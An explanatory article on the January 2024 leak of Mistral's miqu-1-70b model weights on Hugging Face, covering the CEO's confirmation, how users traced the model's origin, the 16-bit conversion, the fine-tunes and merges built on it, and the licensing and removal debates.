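# The leak of Mistral's miqu-1-70b model in January 2024

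## What was posted and what Mistral said

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It had about 70 billion parameters, and its page named no developer. People who tried it found it close to the best models available for download at the time, and many suspected that it came from Mistral AI, a Paris company less than a year old. On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed that it did, writing that an employee of one of Mistral's customers had leaked an older model.

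### Weights, API access and Mistral's models

A language model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a fairly short program that combines them with the text so far to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training, the process that finds the weights, requires large clusters of specialised chips and accounts for most of the cost. The program that runs a common type of model is public, so anyone who has the weights has, for practical purposes, the model. They can run it on their own machines, train it further, remove its refusals and pass copies on. The developer can't see this or shut the copies down.

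Companies that sell AI often keep a model's weights private and offer access through an API. The customer sends text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them, or close the account. A customer's employee could leak the model's answers or the account key, which the developer can cancel, but not the model itself, because the customer never has a copy.

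Mistral published the weights of Mistral 7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters, in September 2023 and those of the larger Mixtral 8x7B in December, and anyone could download them. In January 2024 its strongest model, Mistral Medium, was available only through the API. Mistral also gave some customers access to models before or outside their general release, and Mensch revealed in his statement that at least one of these companies had held weights that Mistral had never published.

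### From the upload to the confirmation

VentureBeat, a technology news site, dated the upload to "on or about January 28", but the repository containing the model's files is slightly older. A user with the handle "miqudev" created *miqu-1-70b* on 26 January and uploaded the first model file the same day. Both dates could be right, because an owner can keep a repository private while filling it, and the upload dates do not show when miqudev made this one public. It must have been public by 28 January, because by then another user, alpindale, had started to publish a conversion of the files in *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*.

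Also on 28 January, according to VentureBeat, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The poster may or may not have been miqudev. News of the model spread to X and LinkedIn, mostly because of its test scores. It equalled or beat Mixtral in most of the early community tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. VentureBeat reported that it came near GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges the emotions of characters in a dialogue. These were quick trials by enthusiasts, but the results led people to ask who had trained the model.

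Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Users agreed less on how the model had got out. Some thought Mistral had released it on purpose and was pretending otherwise. This was somewhat plausible, because the company had released Mistral 7B through a magnet link, a string of text that lets a file-sharing program find a download, as 404 Media reported, and had launched Mixtral in a similar way. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer. Technical clues in the files also suggested that the model was Mistral's, but gave little indication of who had posted it.

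Mensch answered on X on 31 January, and readers of Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024) were discussing his statement that evening.

### The model card and the three files

A model card is the description on a model's page. miqudev's card, *miqu 70b*, was 491 bytes long, or a few sentences, and almost all of it was practical advice. It called the model the "first model in the potential series", though a year later the repository still held only this one. It gave the prompt format as "Mistral". A prompt format is the set of markers that users put around each question so that the model can tell where it starts and stops. In capitals, miqudev warned users not to change the RoPE settings, which govern how the model encodes the positions of words and have to match the values used in training. The card said the model had been trained on texts of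 up to 32,000 tokens, or pieces of words. It ended with the two sampling settings that miqudev had tried, which control how random the choice of each word is. The card didn't mention a developer, a licence or the training data, but the name of the prompt format hinted at where the model came from.

miqudev posted the model as three files, each a complete copy at a different level of compression. The smallest was uploaded before miqudev wrote the card, followed by the middle one and then the largest. All three were in GGUF, a file format that packs a model's weights, vocabulary and settings together for programs such as llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers.

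The compression method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly distribute weights at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 different values, while 4 bits allow only 16. Because 16 values are so few, the software divides the weights into small blocks and fits a separate scale to each block. If the weights in one block lie between −0.08 and 0.07, 16 evenly spaced levels are 0.01 apart, and the software rounds a weight of 0.0234 to 0.02. Converting the file back to 16 bits, known as dequantization, stores 0.02 in a longer format but cannot recover the lost 0.0034. A large model tolerates a good deal of this rounding, though its answers get worse as the levels get coarser.

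The smallest file was compressed to about 3 bits per parameter. It has 25.5 billion bytes, or 204 billion bits, and the model has 69 billion parameters according to *miqu 1 70b sf*, the hosting company Featherless AI's listing of a converted copy.

| Copy | Size | Bits per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q2_K file | 25.5 GB | about 3.0 |
| q4_k_m file | 41.4 GB | about 4.8 |
| q5_K_M file | 48.8 GB | about 5.7 |
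| Full 16-bit copy (miqudev posted none) | about 138 GB | 16 |

The digits in the file names are the nominal number of bits per weight. Each file also stores scales for its blocks and keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision, so the "q4" file averages 4.8 bits per weight.

Files of this size are easy to copy. The smallest fits on a 32 GB memory stick and takes about 34 minutes to send over a 100-megabit connection; the largest takes a little over an hour. They are also small enough to use at home. A model has to fit in memory to run at a reasonable speed, and a 138 GB copy needs at least two data-centre graphics processors with 80 GB each. Any of miqudev's three files fits in a desktop computer with 64 GB of ordinary memory, though it would run slowly. A model of this type reads all its weights for every token it produces, and a desktop's memory delivers perhaps 50 to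 90 GB a second, so the 41.4 GB file yields one or two tokens a second. Two 24 GB gaming cards can just about hold that file between them and are several times faster. Hobbyists already owned such machines, so they could use the model on the day it appeared.

### Mensch's statement

Mensch's post is only a few sentences long, and VentureBeat printed most of it. Mensch began by blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". By this account, the leak came from someone at a company Mistral had chosen to supply, not from Mistral's own staff or a break-in to its systems. "Over-enthusiastic" is a forgiving description, and Mensch gave no facts about the employee's motive. Mensch also did not say whether the employee was miqudev or had passed the files to miqudev.

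The leaked version of the model was "quantised (and watermarked)". The posted files were consistent with the term "quantised", but it is unclear from this description who quantised them. Mistral may have supplied compressed copies, or someone may have compressed a fuller copy afterwards. A watermark is a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour that lets the owner recognise a copy. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the owner may also be able to tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral's watermark was of this kind or whether it helped identify the employee.

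Mensch also called it "an old model we trained and distributed quite openly". This wording is strange because Mistral had not published the model, and he said in the next sentence that the purpose had been to start work quickly with "a few selected customers". He most likely meant that several companies received the weights under fairly loose conditions. If so, Mistral had accepted some risk of a leak so that it could start work sooner.

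According to Mensch, Mistral had "retrained this model from Llama 2" as soon as it had access to its entire computing cluster, and the pretraining ended on the day Mistral 7B came out. Llama 2 is a family of models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, whose weights Meta had released for others to build on. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a large body of general text, before the shorter stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and Mistral released Mistral 7B 71 days later, on 27 September, so the pretraining took at most about ten weeks, and less if Mistral had to wait for its cluster. The "old" model had finished pretraining four months before the leak.

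"From Llama 2" more naturally means that Mistral started from Meta's weights and trained them further on a large amount of text, which is called continued pretraining. "Retrained" could in principle mean that Mistral used Meta's design but started from random weights. The short schedule favours the first reading, since continued pretraining can stop much sooner than training from scratch. The question-and-answer format on miqudev's card suggests that the leaked version had also been through some instruction training, in which case it was finished somewhat later than 27 September.

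Mensch closed by saying that Mistral had made "good progress since" and told readers to "stay tuned". VentureBeat and The Decoder took this as a hint that a GPT-4-level model was coming. The message was also convenient for Mistral, which was charging for Mistral Medium while people downloaded a rival to it for free.

Mensch is the only source for the public account of who leaked the model. The press reports all quote the same post, so they add no independent support, and Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer and published no evidence. Mensch was well placed to know, since Mistral knew which companies it had supplied, but also had an interest in this account, because a customer's carelessness was less embarrassing than a break-in at Mistral. However, Mensch also volunteered that a model Mistral had been supplying to customers began as Meta's, which was unflattering for a company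 that had become known for training its own. That admission makes the statement somewhat more believable, though it is not evidence about the employee.

### "Might consider attribution"

Mensch also proposed an edit to the model's Hugging Face repository, from the account "arthurmensch", under the title "might consider attribution". VentureBeat described these words as a comment, and The Decoder called them a joking reply. Any Hugging Face user can propose a change to the files in someone else's repository, and the change takes effect if the owner merges (accepts) it. Mensch's proposal was number 10 on the page. Number 7 dates from 30 January and the press had the story on 31 January, so Mensch must have made the proposal on one of those two days.

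Mensch's edit in effect acknowledged the leaked model as Mistral's. It enlarged the model card from 491 bytes to 8.53 kB. The later version of the card, *miqu 70b*, has the words "Leaked from" near the top, above a huge letter M made of block characters, apparently Mistral's logo. The M contains about 2,600 characters at three bytes each, or just under 8 kB, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

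miqudev merged the change, which the repository's history lists as "Might consider attribution (#10)" with both account names beside it. The merge happened by 4 February, when miqudev accepted a later edit, modster's *Add miku.mp4 to the readme*, with the comment "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). miqudev was still maintaining the page four days after Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, publicly confirmed the leak. Mensch had not asked Hugging Face or miqudev to take the files down. At least one user did, citing his post in a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, and most of those who replied objected to the idea or mocked it.

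## How outsiders worked out where the model came from

Before Mensch's statement, outsiders had only the files and a few sentences from miqudev to go on. They had five explanations for the model:

- **Leaked Mistral Medium.** Someone had obtained the weights of Mistral's best model, which the company offered only through its API.
- **An imitation of Mistral Medium.** Someone had collected a large number of its answers through the API and trained another model on them, which is called distillation.
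- **A private fine-tune of Llama 2.** An outsider had trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter model a little further and given it a suggestive name.
- **A version of CodeLlama 70B.** This was Meta's adaptation of Llama 2 for programming, which Meta released on 29 January, three days after miqudev's first upload.
- **A deliberate release by Mistral.** The company had posted the model itself and was keeping quiet about it.

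By 30 January, outsiders had not settled where miqu came from. AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), an issue of a newsletter that summarises AI discussions on Discord and X, described miqu as possibly a leak or a distillation of Mistral Medium, "not proven either way". On one Discord server for people who run models at home, users argued over whether it was Mistral Medium or a fine-tuned Llama 2.

The theory that Mistral released miqu deliberately rested on the company's habit of releasing models through bare download links. Testing the model could not confirm or exclude this theory, because it concerned who posted the files. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Mixtral of experts* that Mistral published its full write-up of Mixtral three days after releasing the model as a torrent, a file-sharing download. A few days of silence about miqu were therefore not strange in themselves. However,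 miqudev's page had no licence, while Mistral had released Mixtral under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and alter a model.

### The name, the prompt format and the architecture

Like Labonne, Second State, a company that makes software for running models, read the name as "Mistral quantized". The name is weak evidence, because miqudev could have chosen any name, and an impostor seeking attention would have chosen one like this. "Miqu" also sounds like the name of Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop singer, and some users spelled it "Miku".

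The prompt format is somewhat better evidence, because users could check that the model behaved well with it. Mistral's format puts each question between a pair of instruction markers. Llama 2's official chat version uses almost the same format but repeats a start-of-text marker before every exchange, while *miqu 70b* has it only once. A hobbyist fine-tuning Llama 2 had little reason to pick Mistral's variant. Several popular models built on Llama 2, such as Goliath 120B and lzlv 70B, used a different format called Vicuna, and CodeLlama 70B had its own unusual format. However, someone imitating Mistral Medium might well have copied its format along with its answers.

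The model's architecture suggested a link to Meta's Llama 2 70B. A user called 152334H converted the largest file to 16 bits and could load the result with the standard program for Llama models. The model was also the same size as Llama 2 70B, with about 69 billion parameters. This ruled out a model of Mixtral's type, in which each layer has eight alternative blocks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. People took some time to see this. AI News linked to two posts on X by a user called nisten, apparently about miqu. In one, nisten thought the design was Mixtral's. In the other, which began "False alarm", nisten described a "frankenstein" with duplicated layers. But nisten counted 80 layers, which is the normal number for Llama 2 70B.

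A company training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch would be unlikely to choose exactly Meta's dimensions unless it copied them. The architecture therefore made it more likely that the model was derived from Llama 2, whether as a private fine-tune, CodeLlama or an imitation of Mistral Medium built on Meta's weights. It was not evidence against Mistral Medium itself, because Mistral had not disclosed how it built that model.

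### Context length and style

miqudev's card gave a context of 32,000 tokens, the length of text the model could handle at once. Llama 2's limit was 4,096. Mistral had made 32,000 something of a house standard: the name of the Mixtral torrent included "32kseqlen", and Anakin AI's *Has Mistral-Medium Been Leaked?*, a company blog post, gave the same length for Mistral Medium. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) recorded that Mistral had also raised its small model from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 in a later version. The long context therefore pointed towards Mistral, but not very strongly. Nous Research, a group that publishes its own fine-tunes, had already extended Llama 2 70B to 32,000 tokens.

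Anyone with API access could also send Mistral Medium and miqu the same questions. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, thought the two responded similarly, though miqu did worse at tasks that took more intelligence. Nexesenex, a French-speaking user who made smaller versions of the files, found that miqu could hold a proper conversation in French, which was unusual for a Llama 2 model. Such similarities count against the theories that miqu came from CodeLlama or was a private fine-tune on unrelated data. They don't show whether miqu was leaked or was trained to imitate Mistral's model, since an imitation would also give similar answers.

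Comparing outputs word for word would not have helped much either. 152334H gave the same prompt to the 16-bit conversion and to the compressed file it came from, and the two replies were identical for 22 words before diverging. Since two copies of one model can diverge so quickly, differences in wording between miqu and Mistral Medium prove little about whether they are the same model. Long identical passages would have been more informative.

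### The RoPE base

The most technical clue was the setting that miqudev had warned users in capitals not to change. A language model relates words to one another through attention. For each token, every attention head produces a list of d numbers, a vector, and compares it with the vectors of earlier tokens. The comparison alone takes no account of word order. RoPE, short for rotary position embedding, adds the order by rotating the vectors. It divides the d numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns pair i through an angle of

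position × b^(−2i/d) radians,

where b is the RoPE base and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. The comparison between two tokens then depends on the distance between them.

In Llama 2 70B, d is 128, so each head has 64 pairs. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token whatever the base b is, and completes a turn in about six tokens. The slowest pair, number 63, takes 2π × b^(126/128) tokens, which is about 54,000 at Llama 2's base of 10,000 and about 5 million at a base of 1,000,000.

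Developers raise the base to extend a model's context. Llama 2 was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, over which its slowest pair turns only 27 degrees. In a longer text, the pair reaches angles that never occurred in training, and the predictions break down. With a base of 1,000,000, the same pair turns only about 2 degrees over 32,000 tokens, well within the range covered in training. The fast pairs don't cause this problem because they already went through many full turns in training.

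The model then has to train with the new base, since the change alters what each angle means. For example, pair 32, in the middle, turns by 1 radian over 100 tokens at a base of 10,000, but takes 1,000 tokens to turn as far at a base of 1,000,000. If someone runs a model at 10,000 after it was trained at 1,000,000, a word 100 tokens back has the angle that meant 1,000 tokens back during training. This makes the model measurably worse, so an outsider can get a rough idea of the training base by trying several and seeing which works best.

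### Nexesenex's perplexity tests

Nexesenex did this with the smallest file, using perplexity as the measure. To compute perplexity, a program runs the model over a text and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

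Nexesenex used text from Wikipedia in stretches of 512 tokens, and put CodeLlama 70B, compressed to a similar degree, through the same test.

| RoPE base | miqu-1-70b | CodeLlama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5.34 | 6.57 |
| 50,000 | 4.88 | 6.82 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 | 7.11 |
| 500,000 | 4.66 | 8.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.65 | 9.79 |

miqu did 15% worse at 10,000 than at 1,000,000, while CodeLlama did 49% worse at 1,000,000 than at 10,000. The test can't determine the exact value miqu was trained with, because the model did almost as well at 500,000 as at 1,000,000, but that value was clearly high.

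The difference was much larger on longer stretches of text. Perplexity normally falls as a text gets longer, because the model has more context for each prediction. At 4,096 tokens, miqu scored 3.86 and CodeLlama 5.61. At 6,144 tokens, miqu improved to 3.69, while CodeLlama's score rose to 153.6, which is close to useless. Unlike miqu, CodeLlama 70B had evidently not learned to handle text much beyond 4,096 tokens.

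This rules out CodeLlama 70B for practical purposes. To turn it into miqu, someone would have had to retrain it with a new base, extend its context and make it much better at ordinary English. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, CodeLlama scored 76% and miqu about 86%. They would also have had to finish before Meta released CodeLlama 70B.

But the tests didn't show that the model came from Mistral. Meta had trained the smaller CodeLlama models with a base of 1,000,000 and had published the method, so anyone with enough computing power could use it. Mistral had also raised the base in the later version of its small model, and users on Discord were discussing that change in the same week. So Mistral would be expected to use a high base, but so would any competent group that wanted a long-context Llama 2.

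Nexesenex also ran the Nous Research extension of Llama 2 and a hobbyist fine-tune called WinterGoddess. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the Nous Research model scored 44%, WinterGoddess 55% and miqu 57%, all at roughly 3 bits per weight. Nexesenex concluded that miqu performed about as expected for a fine-tuned Llama 2. Based on this evidence, an unknown fine-tuner could still have made miqu.

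### Benchmark scores

Most of the excitement came from capability tests. On 30 January a user called N8 Programs posted a score of 83.5 on EQ-Bench, which tests how well models judge emotions in dialogue, and wrote that only GPT-4 did better. TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024) reproduced the post. AI News reported a score of 84.5. The next day a user called anton posted results on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Second State reprinted the results.

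152334H tested the 16-bit conversion on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face tested the same conversion for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six tests.

Wolfram Ravenwolf, who regularly compared models for home use, got a much weaker result on 18 multiple-choice questions from German data-protection exams. Models answered the questions once after reading the course material and once without it. Anakin AI reprinted the result in a table without naming Ravenwolf.

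| Test | Who ran it, and on which copy | miqu's score | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EQ-Bench | N8 Programs, q4_k_m file | 83.5 | Above Mistral Medium, below GPT-4 |
| MT-Bench | anton, copy not stated | Not quoted | Just behind Mistral Medium |
| HumanEval | anton, copy not stated | About 61% | |
| MMLU | 152334H, 16-bit conversion | 74.0% | Mistral Medium: 75.3% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face, 16-bit conversion | 76.59 | |
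| German exams | Ravenwolf, q5_K_M file | 17/18, then 13/18 | GPT-4: 18/18 both times |

N8 Programs had placed miqu second in the world, but Ravenwolf's ranking put it 19th, below Mixtral and below a model half its size. The model also failed to follow an instruction to reply only "OK" when given information.

The scores are hard to compare, partly because people tested different copies. Compression also does more damage on some tests than on others. The smallest file scored 86.0% on 2,000 HellaSwag questions, almost matching the 16-bit conversion's 86.9%, but its perplexity over a longer run of Wikipedia text was 4.31, against 3.84 for a slightly larger version that Nexesenex made (lower is better). The 16-bit conversion was made from the 5-bit file and was no better than it, so nobody outside Mistral could measure the model at full precision. A comparison with Mistral Medium, which Mistral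 ran on its own servers, might therefore understate miqu's performance.

The small number of questions was probably a bigger problem. A model that gets 13 out of 18 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 87%. Even on HumanEval, the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

Testing methods also differed. 152334H got 74% on MMLU, while Nexesenex, using a different program and 313 questions, got 47% on the smallest file. Compression explains only a little of the gap, since a less compressed version still scored 50% in Nexesenex's set-up. The two set-ups' MMLU scores are therefore not comparable.

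These scores also date from early 2024. Hugging Face later switched its leaderboard to harder tests, on which the same conversion averaged 28.82 and scored 10.8 on difficult mathematics problems.

The benchmark scores were limited evidence of miqu's origin, because two unrelated models can have the same MMLU score. They showed that miqu was about as good as Mistral Medium, which made a leak or a close imitation more plausible and a casual fine-tune less plausible.

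### Was it Mistral Medium?

Mensch said that Mistral had trained the model and that a customer's employee had leaked it. If his account is accurate, the model was not an outsider's imitation or fine-tune, and Mistral did not release it deliberately. It would also mean that both sides of the Discord argument were partly right, because the model was leaked from Mistral and descended from Llama 2. The technical evidence independently supports the Llama 2 part of his account.

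Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had written only "an old model" and neither named Mistral Medium nor mentioned any scores, but many people took his statement to mean more. AI News ran the headline "Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint", a checkpoint being a saved stage of a model's training. Its summary added that Mensch had confirmed the test results. Second State wrote that many considered the post a subtle confirmation, and called the model "aka mistral medium". The Decoder was more careful, and described miqu as an older model based on Llama 2 that had beaten Mistral Medium in some tests.

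One commenter on LessWrong suggested that miqu was a separate model Mistral had made for a customer with sensitive data, who would want to run it locally rather than send the data to an API. If so, miqu would answer like Mistral Medium because Mistral had trained both on the same data, and do worse on hard tasks because it was less capable.

Another commenter replied that, going by Mensch's description, Mistral had probably made miqu by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 70B, much as Meta had made CodeLlama. Miqu would then have been trained on Meta's data as well as Mistral's, so its training data would differ somewhat from Mistral Medium's unless that model had also started from Llama 2. The first commenter accepted this but thought it made little difference, because long further training would make the new data a strong influence on the model.

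Miqu's context length is some evidence that it was closely related to Mistral Medium. Mistral 7B, which came out on the day miqu's pretraining ended, had a context of 8,000 tokens. Miqu's 32,000-token context and high RoPE base match what Mistral was releasing in December, when it also launched Mistral Medium. Mistral may have kept working on the 70-billion-parameter model through the autumn, and that work may have led to Mistral Medium. This is a guess, and Mistral could equally have used the same methods on two separate models.

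Outsiders could check whether miqu began with Meta's weights or only copied Meta's design by comparing the two models' weights, which anyone can download. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes statistical tests of whether two models started from separate random weights. The tests correctly identified every related pair among 21 public models, and they still worked when one model had gone through a lot of further training. Testing miqu against Mistral Medium would require Mistral Medium's weights, which Mistral kept private.

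The answer also mattered for Mistral's business. Meta's licence for Llama 2 covers models built from it, so if Mistral Medium had started from Llama 2, Mistral could not have released it under Apache 2.0 as it had Mixtral, as the second commenter pointed out. Mistral would then have had a legal reason as well as a commercial one to keep its best model closed.

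## What happened to the copies

miqudev's three files suited people who wanted to run the model, but not people who wanted to change it. Most programs for training and merging models work with 16-bit weights in the format of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and not with GGUF files. Two users converted the files within days, and the second conversion became the usual starting point for new models.

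### From the 5-bit file to 16-bit weights

alpindale's conversion came first, by 28 January. A model's weights form large grids of numbers, and a converter has to restore the layout of each grid as well as the numbers in it. 152334H published another version on 30 January, according to Featherless AI, and described its grids as "rotated less wrongly" than alpindale's. distantquant, in *Improved quant*, a post on alpindale's page, then pointed people to the newer one.

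In the 5-bit file that 152334H started from, each weight is stored as one of 32 whole numbers, for example −16 to 15. Suppose the scale for one block of weights gives steps of 0.05. The software compresses a weight by dividing it by 0.05 and rounding to the nearest whole number, and converts it back by multiplying that number by 0.05.

| Original weight | Stored as | After conversion | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
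| 0.13 | 3 | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| −0.42 | −8 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 0.71 | 14 | 0.70 | −0.01 |

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quoted Labonne, who called 152334H's version "unquantized". Its format was unquantized, but the rounding errors from quantization remained.

The 16-bit format still mattered for building new models. Training changes a weight in very small amounts. On the compressed scale, the next values below and above 0.15 are 0.10 and 0.20, so rounding would erase a change of 0.001. Near 0.15, 16-bit numbers are only about 0.0001 apart, so the software can store 0.151. It can also store an average of this weight and the matching weight in another model, which merging requires.

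### Models built on the leak

Undi and IkariDev published a fine-tune called MiquMaid v1 on 31 January, the day Mensch confirmed the leak. According to Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024), it was a quick training run to see how well fine-tuning worked on miqu.

The recipe for another fine-tune, Senku 70B, is public in more detail. Shinoji Research's *Senku-70B-Full* gives the settings. Shinoji Research trained 152334H's weights on SlimOrca, a public collection of questions and answers, with a method called QLoRA. This method freezes each grid of weights W and adds the product of two much narrower grids, B and A:

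new W = W + (α/r) × BA

Here r is the width of the narrow grids and α sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only A and B. Shinoji Research used r = 32 and α = 16. A grid of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million weights, but its A and B together have about 524,000. To save memory, QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights during training, in this case to 4 bits. Shinoji Research therefore compressed weights that 152334H had just expanded. A and B stay at higher precision, so training can still make small changes to them.

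The training made one pass through the data, at most about 230 million tokens, whereas Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, nearly 9,000 times as many. The resulting model narrowly beat GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, though it averaged slightly lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than the conversion it started from.

Midnight-Miqu v1.0 involved no training at all. sophosympatheia, in *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0 GPTQ32G*, described merging 152334H's weights with Midnight Rose, a Llama 2 model for role-play and fiction. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024) dates the merge to 29 February. The method, spherical linear interpolation or SLERP, treats matching sets of weights a and b as two arrows with an angle θ between them, and picks a point on the arc from one to the other:

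merged weights = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] × a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] × b

At t = 0 the result is pure miqu, and at t = 1 it is pure Midnight Rose. sophosympatheia set t to 0 in the first and last layers and raised it to 0.5 in the middle. Raising it to 0.8 made the result too much like Midnight Rose, and using 0.5 across most of the layers gave the weakest version.

The success of this merge with a Llama 2 model also suggests that Mistral started from Meta's weights and did not merely copy the design. Combining two networks weight by weight usually produces nonsense if they started from different random weights. However, a successful merge is a much less careful check than a statistical test.

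Wolfram Ravenwolf, who had tested miqu on the German exams, made a larger model, miqu-1-103b, by repeating some of miqu's layers. According to its Hugging Face page, the model consists of three overlapping slices of the 80-layer original: layers 0–40, 20–60 and 40–80. The middle 40 layers therefore appear twice, giving 120 layers and about 103 billion parameters. The repeated layers are exact copies, so they add no new information, but each token goes through more processing steps. A related model, miquliz-120b, alternates slices of miqu with slices of lzlv, a Llama 2 fine-tune.

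People soon built on these models too. Undi and IkariDev listed two earlier MiquMaids and Midnight-Miqu among the models merged into *MiquMaid-v3-70B*. By April 2025, 152334H's page linked to 25 fine-tunes and 50 merges based directly on the conversion. The true numbers were probably higher, because Hugging Face builds such lists mainly from what uploaders declare.

### Who could license the model?

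Neither Mistral nor miqudev attached a licence. On the model's Hugging Face page, users asked what the terms were and whether Meta's Llama licence applied. One said that without a licence the model was proprietary by default and nobody could legally use it. Another asked Mensch to open-source it, arguing that only a few companies could afford to pretrain such models.

If Mensch's account is right, Meta's terms applied to at least part of the model. Meta's Llama 2 licence allows people to make and distribute derived models if they pass on a copy of the agreement and keep a notice crediting Meta. miqudev's repository contained neither. Adding them would not have solved the problem, since Meta could license its own work but presumably not Mistral's additional training.

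152334H, who had converted the model, added a "NOMERGE License" to it. The licence copies the short, permissive MIT software licence but changes "merge" to "NOT merge" in the list of permitted uses. Another clause forbids combining the weights with others without the licence holder's permission and bans the merging program mergekit by name. In a Hugging Face discussion, the user ehartford called this a "cute move", since a leaker had no right to license a leaked model. 152334H may have had nothing to do with the leak, but the objection also applies to a converter. Another user asked whether the ban would cover new weights calculated from the old ones with a formula, which is roughly what merging is.

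Other uploaders dealt with the problem in different ways:

| Model | Terms its makers gave |
| --- | --- |
| Senku 70B | Public domain, but only for Shinoji Research's own changes |
| MiquMaid v1 | Creative Commons, non-commercial use with credit |
| Midnight-Miqu v1.0 | Personal use only, at the user's own legal risk |
| miqu-1-103b | None; Ravenwolf held that nobody can license weights |

Shinoji Research released *Senku-70B* as a 1.66 GB file that contains only the adapter's A and B matrices and is useless without a copy of miqu. But it also posted the complete model, which includes the leaked weights. One uploader's licence file on Hugging Face refers readers to the licence in miqudev's repository, even though that repository had no licence.

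No court has ruled on who, if anyone, had rights over miqu. Ravenwolf wrote under "What I know" that machine-made weights are not copyrightable. Some legal scholars take a similar view, because copyright generally requires a human author and an automated process sets the weights, but the question is unsettled and Ravenwolf was too confident.

As a French company, Mistral might also have invoked the European Union's separate database right, which covers collections arranged systematically or methodically. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* finds it hard to say whether weights qualify. Anyone can look up a single weight in the file, but the number means nothing to a person on its own.

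Mistral would probably have had a stronger claim against the employee or the customer, if they had signed a contract to keep the weights private, than against people who downloaded the files without signing anything. Trade-secret law can sometimes apply to people who knew the information had leaked, but that too remains untested here.

Companies offered these models despite the uncertainty. Featherless listed Midnight-Miqu on its hosting service with the warning against commercial use. In August 2026, developers could still use a later version through an API, and Puter's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* described it as built from leaked weights.

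### The argument over removal

In *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked Hugging Face to remove the model unless miqudev explained its origin within a set time. The user argued that Mistral deserved respect for the models it had already given away, and that leaving the leak up would set a "dangerous precedent" because companies might share less on a site that hosted stolen work.

Users replied with both principled and practical objections to removing the files. One claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of Meta's first Llama model. Another argued that the technology was too important to lock away in a company, and that people could study and improve a public copy. A third wanted Hugging Face to ask Mistral first, since the company did not seem to mind. Another user was already sharing the files by torrent, and one promised to upload them again if they disappeared.

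The practical objection was correct that Hugging Face could not delete the files from people's computers, but the site could have made the model much harder to find and build on. The makers of Senku, Midnight-Miqu and miqu-1-103b all started from 152334H's copy on Hugging Face and published their models there. Removing the original, the conversions and the derived models would probably have kept miqu among a smaller group of enthusiasts. The fear about precedent was also reasonable, although Mistral continued to publish weights.

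Hugging Face left the repository up. Copies of miqudev's page from November 2024 and April 2025 show all three files, and a Hugging Face listing from April 2025 gives 712 downloads a month. A May 2026 copy on an unofficial mirror still has download commands. Hugging Face generates these from a repository's contents, so the files were probably still there. MiquMaid v1 and miqu-1-103b were also still on the site that summer.

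### Why Mistral may not have sought removal

Mistral did not publicly ask for the model's removal, and The Decoder reported that the company appeared to have no plans to do so. If it asked privately, the request failed. Mistral gave no reasons, so the following explanations are inferences.

The simplest explanation for Mistral not demanding the files' removal is that it had little to gain. Thousands of people could have had copies by the time Mensch responded to the leak, and he was already saying that Mistral had moved on to better models. A legal demand would have drawn more attention to an old model.

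Mistral also depended on the goodwill of the people downloading miqu, who tested the company's open models, wrote software for them and recommended them to employers. One user in the NOMERGE discussion recalled Meta asking Hugging Face and GitHub to take down copies of the first Llama model, and contrasted this with Mensch's relaxed response. By joking about attribution, Mensch could claim credit for a popular model without starting a dispute.

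A legal motive is possible but more speculative. A copyright notice would have required Mistral to claim rights over weights it had developed from Meta's, and someone might have challenged that claim. This legal risk would matter less if Mistral had already decided that removal was not worth the trouble. Mistral's silence did not amount to a licence. sophosympatheia wrote that Mistral had "been cool about it so far", but warned users about the risk.

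### What Mistral has published since

Miqu outlasted the commercial model it resembled. Mistral retired the original Mistral Medium from its API on 16 June 2025, according to ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, a page that tracks changes to the company's products. Mistral later released the weights of a much stronger model in the same line, Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral (2026) dates to 28 April 2026. It has 128 billion parameters and a context of 256,000 tokens, eight times miqu's. A copy of its Hugging Face page shows about 91,000 downloads in a month.

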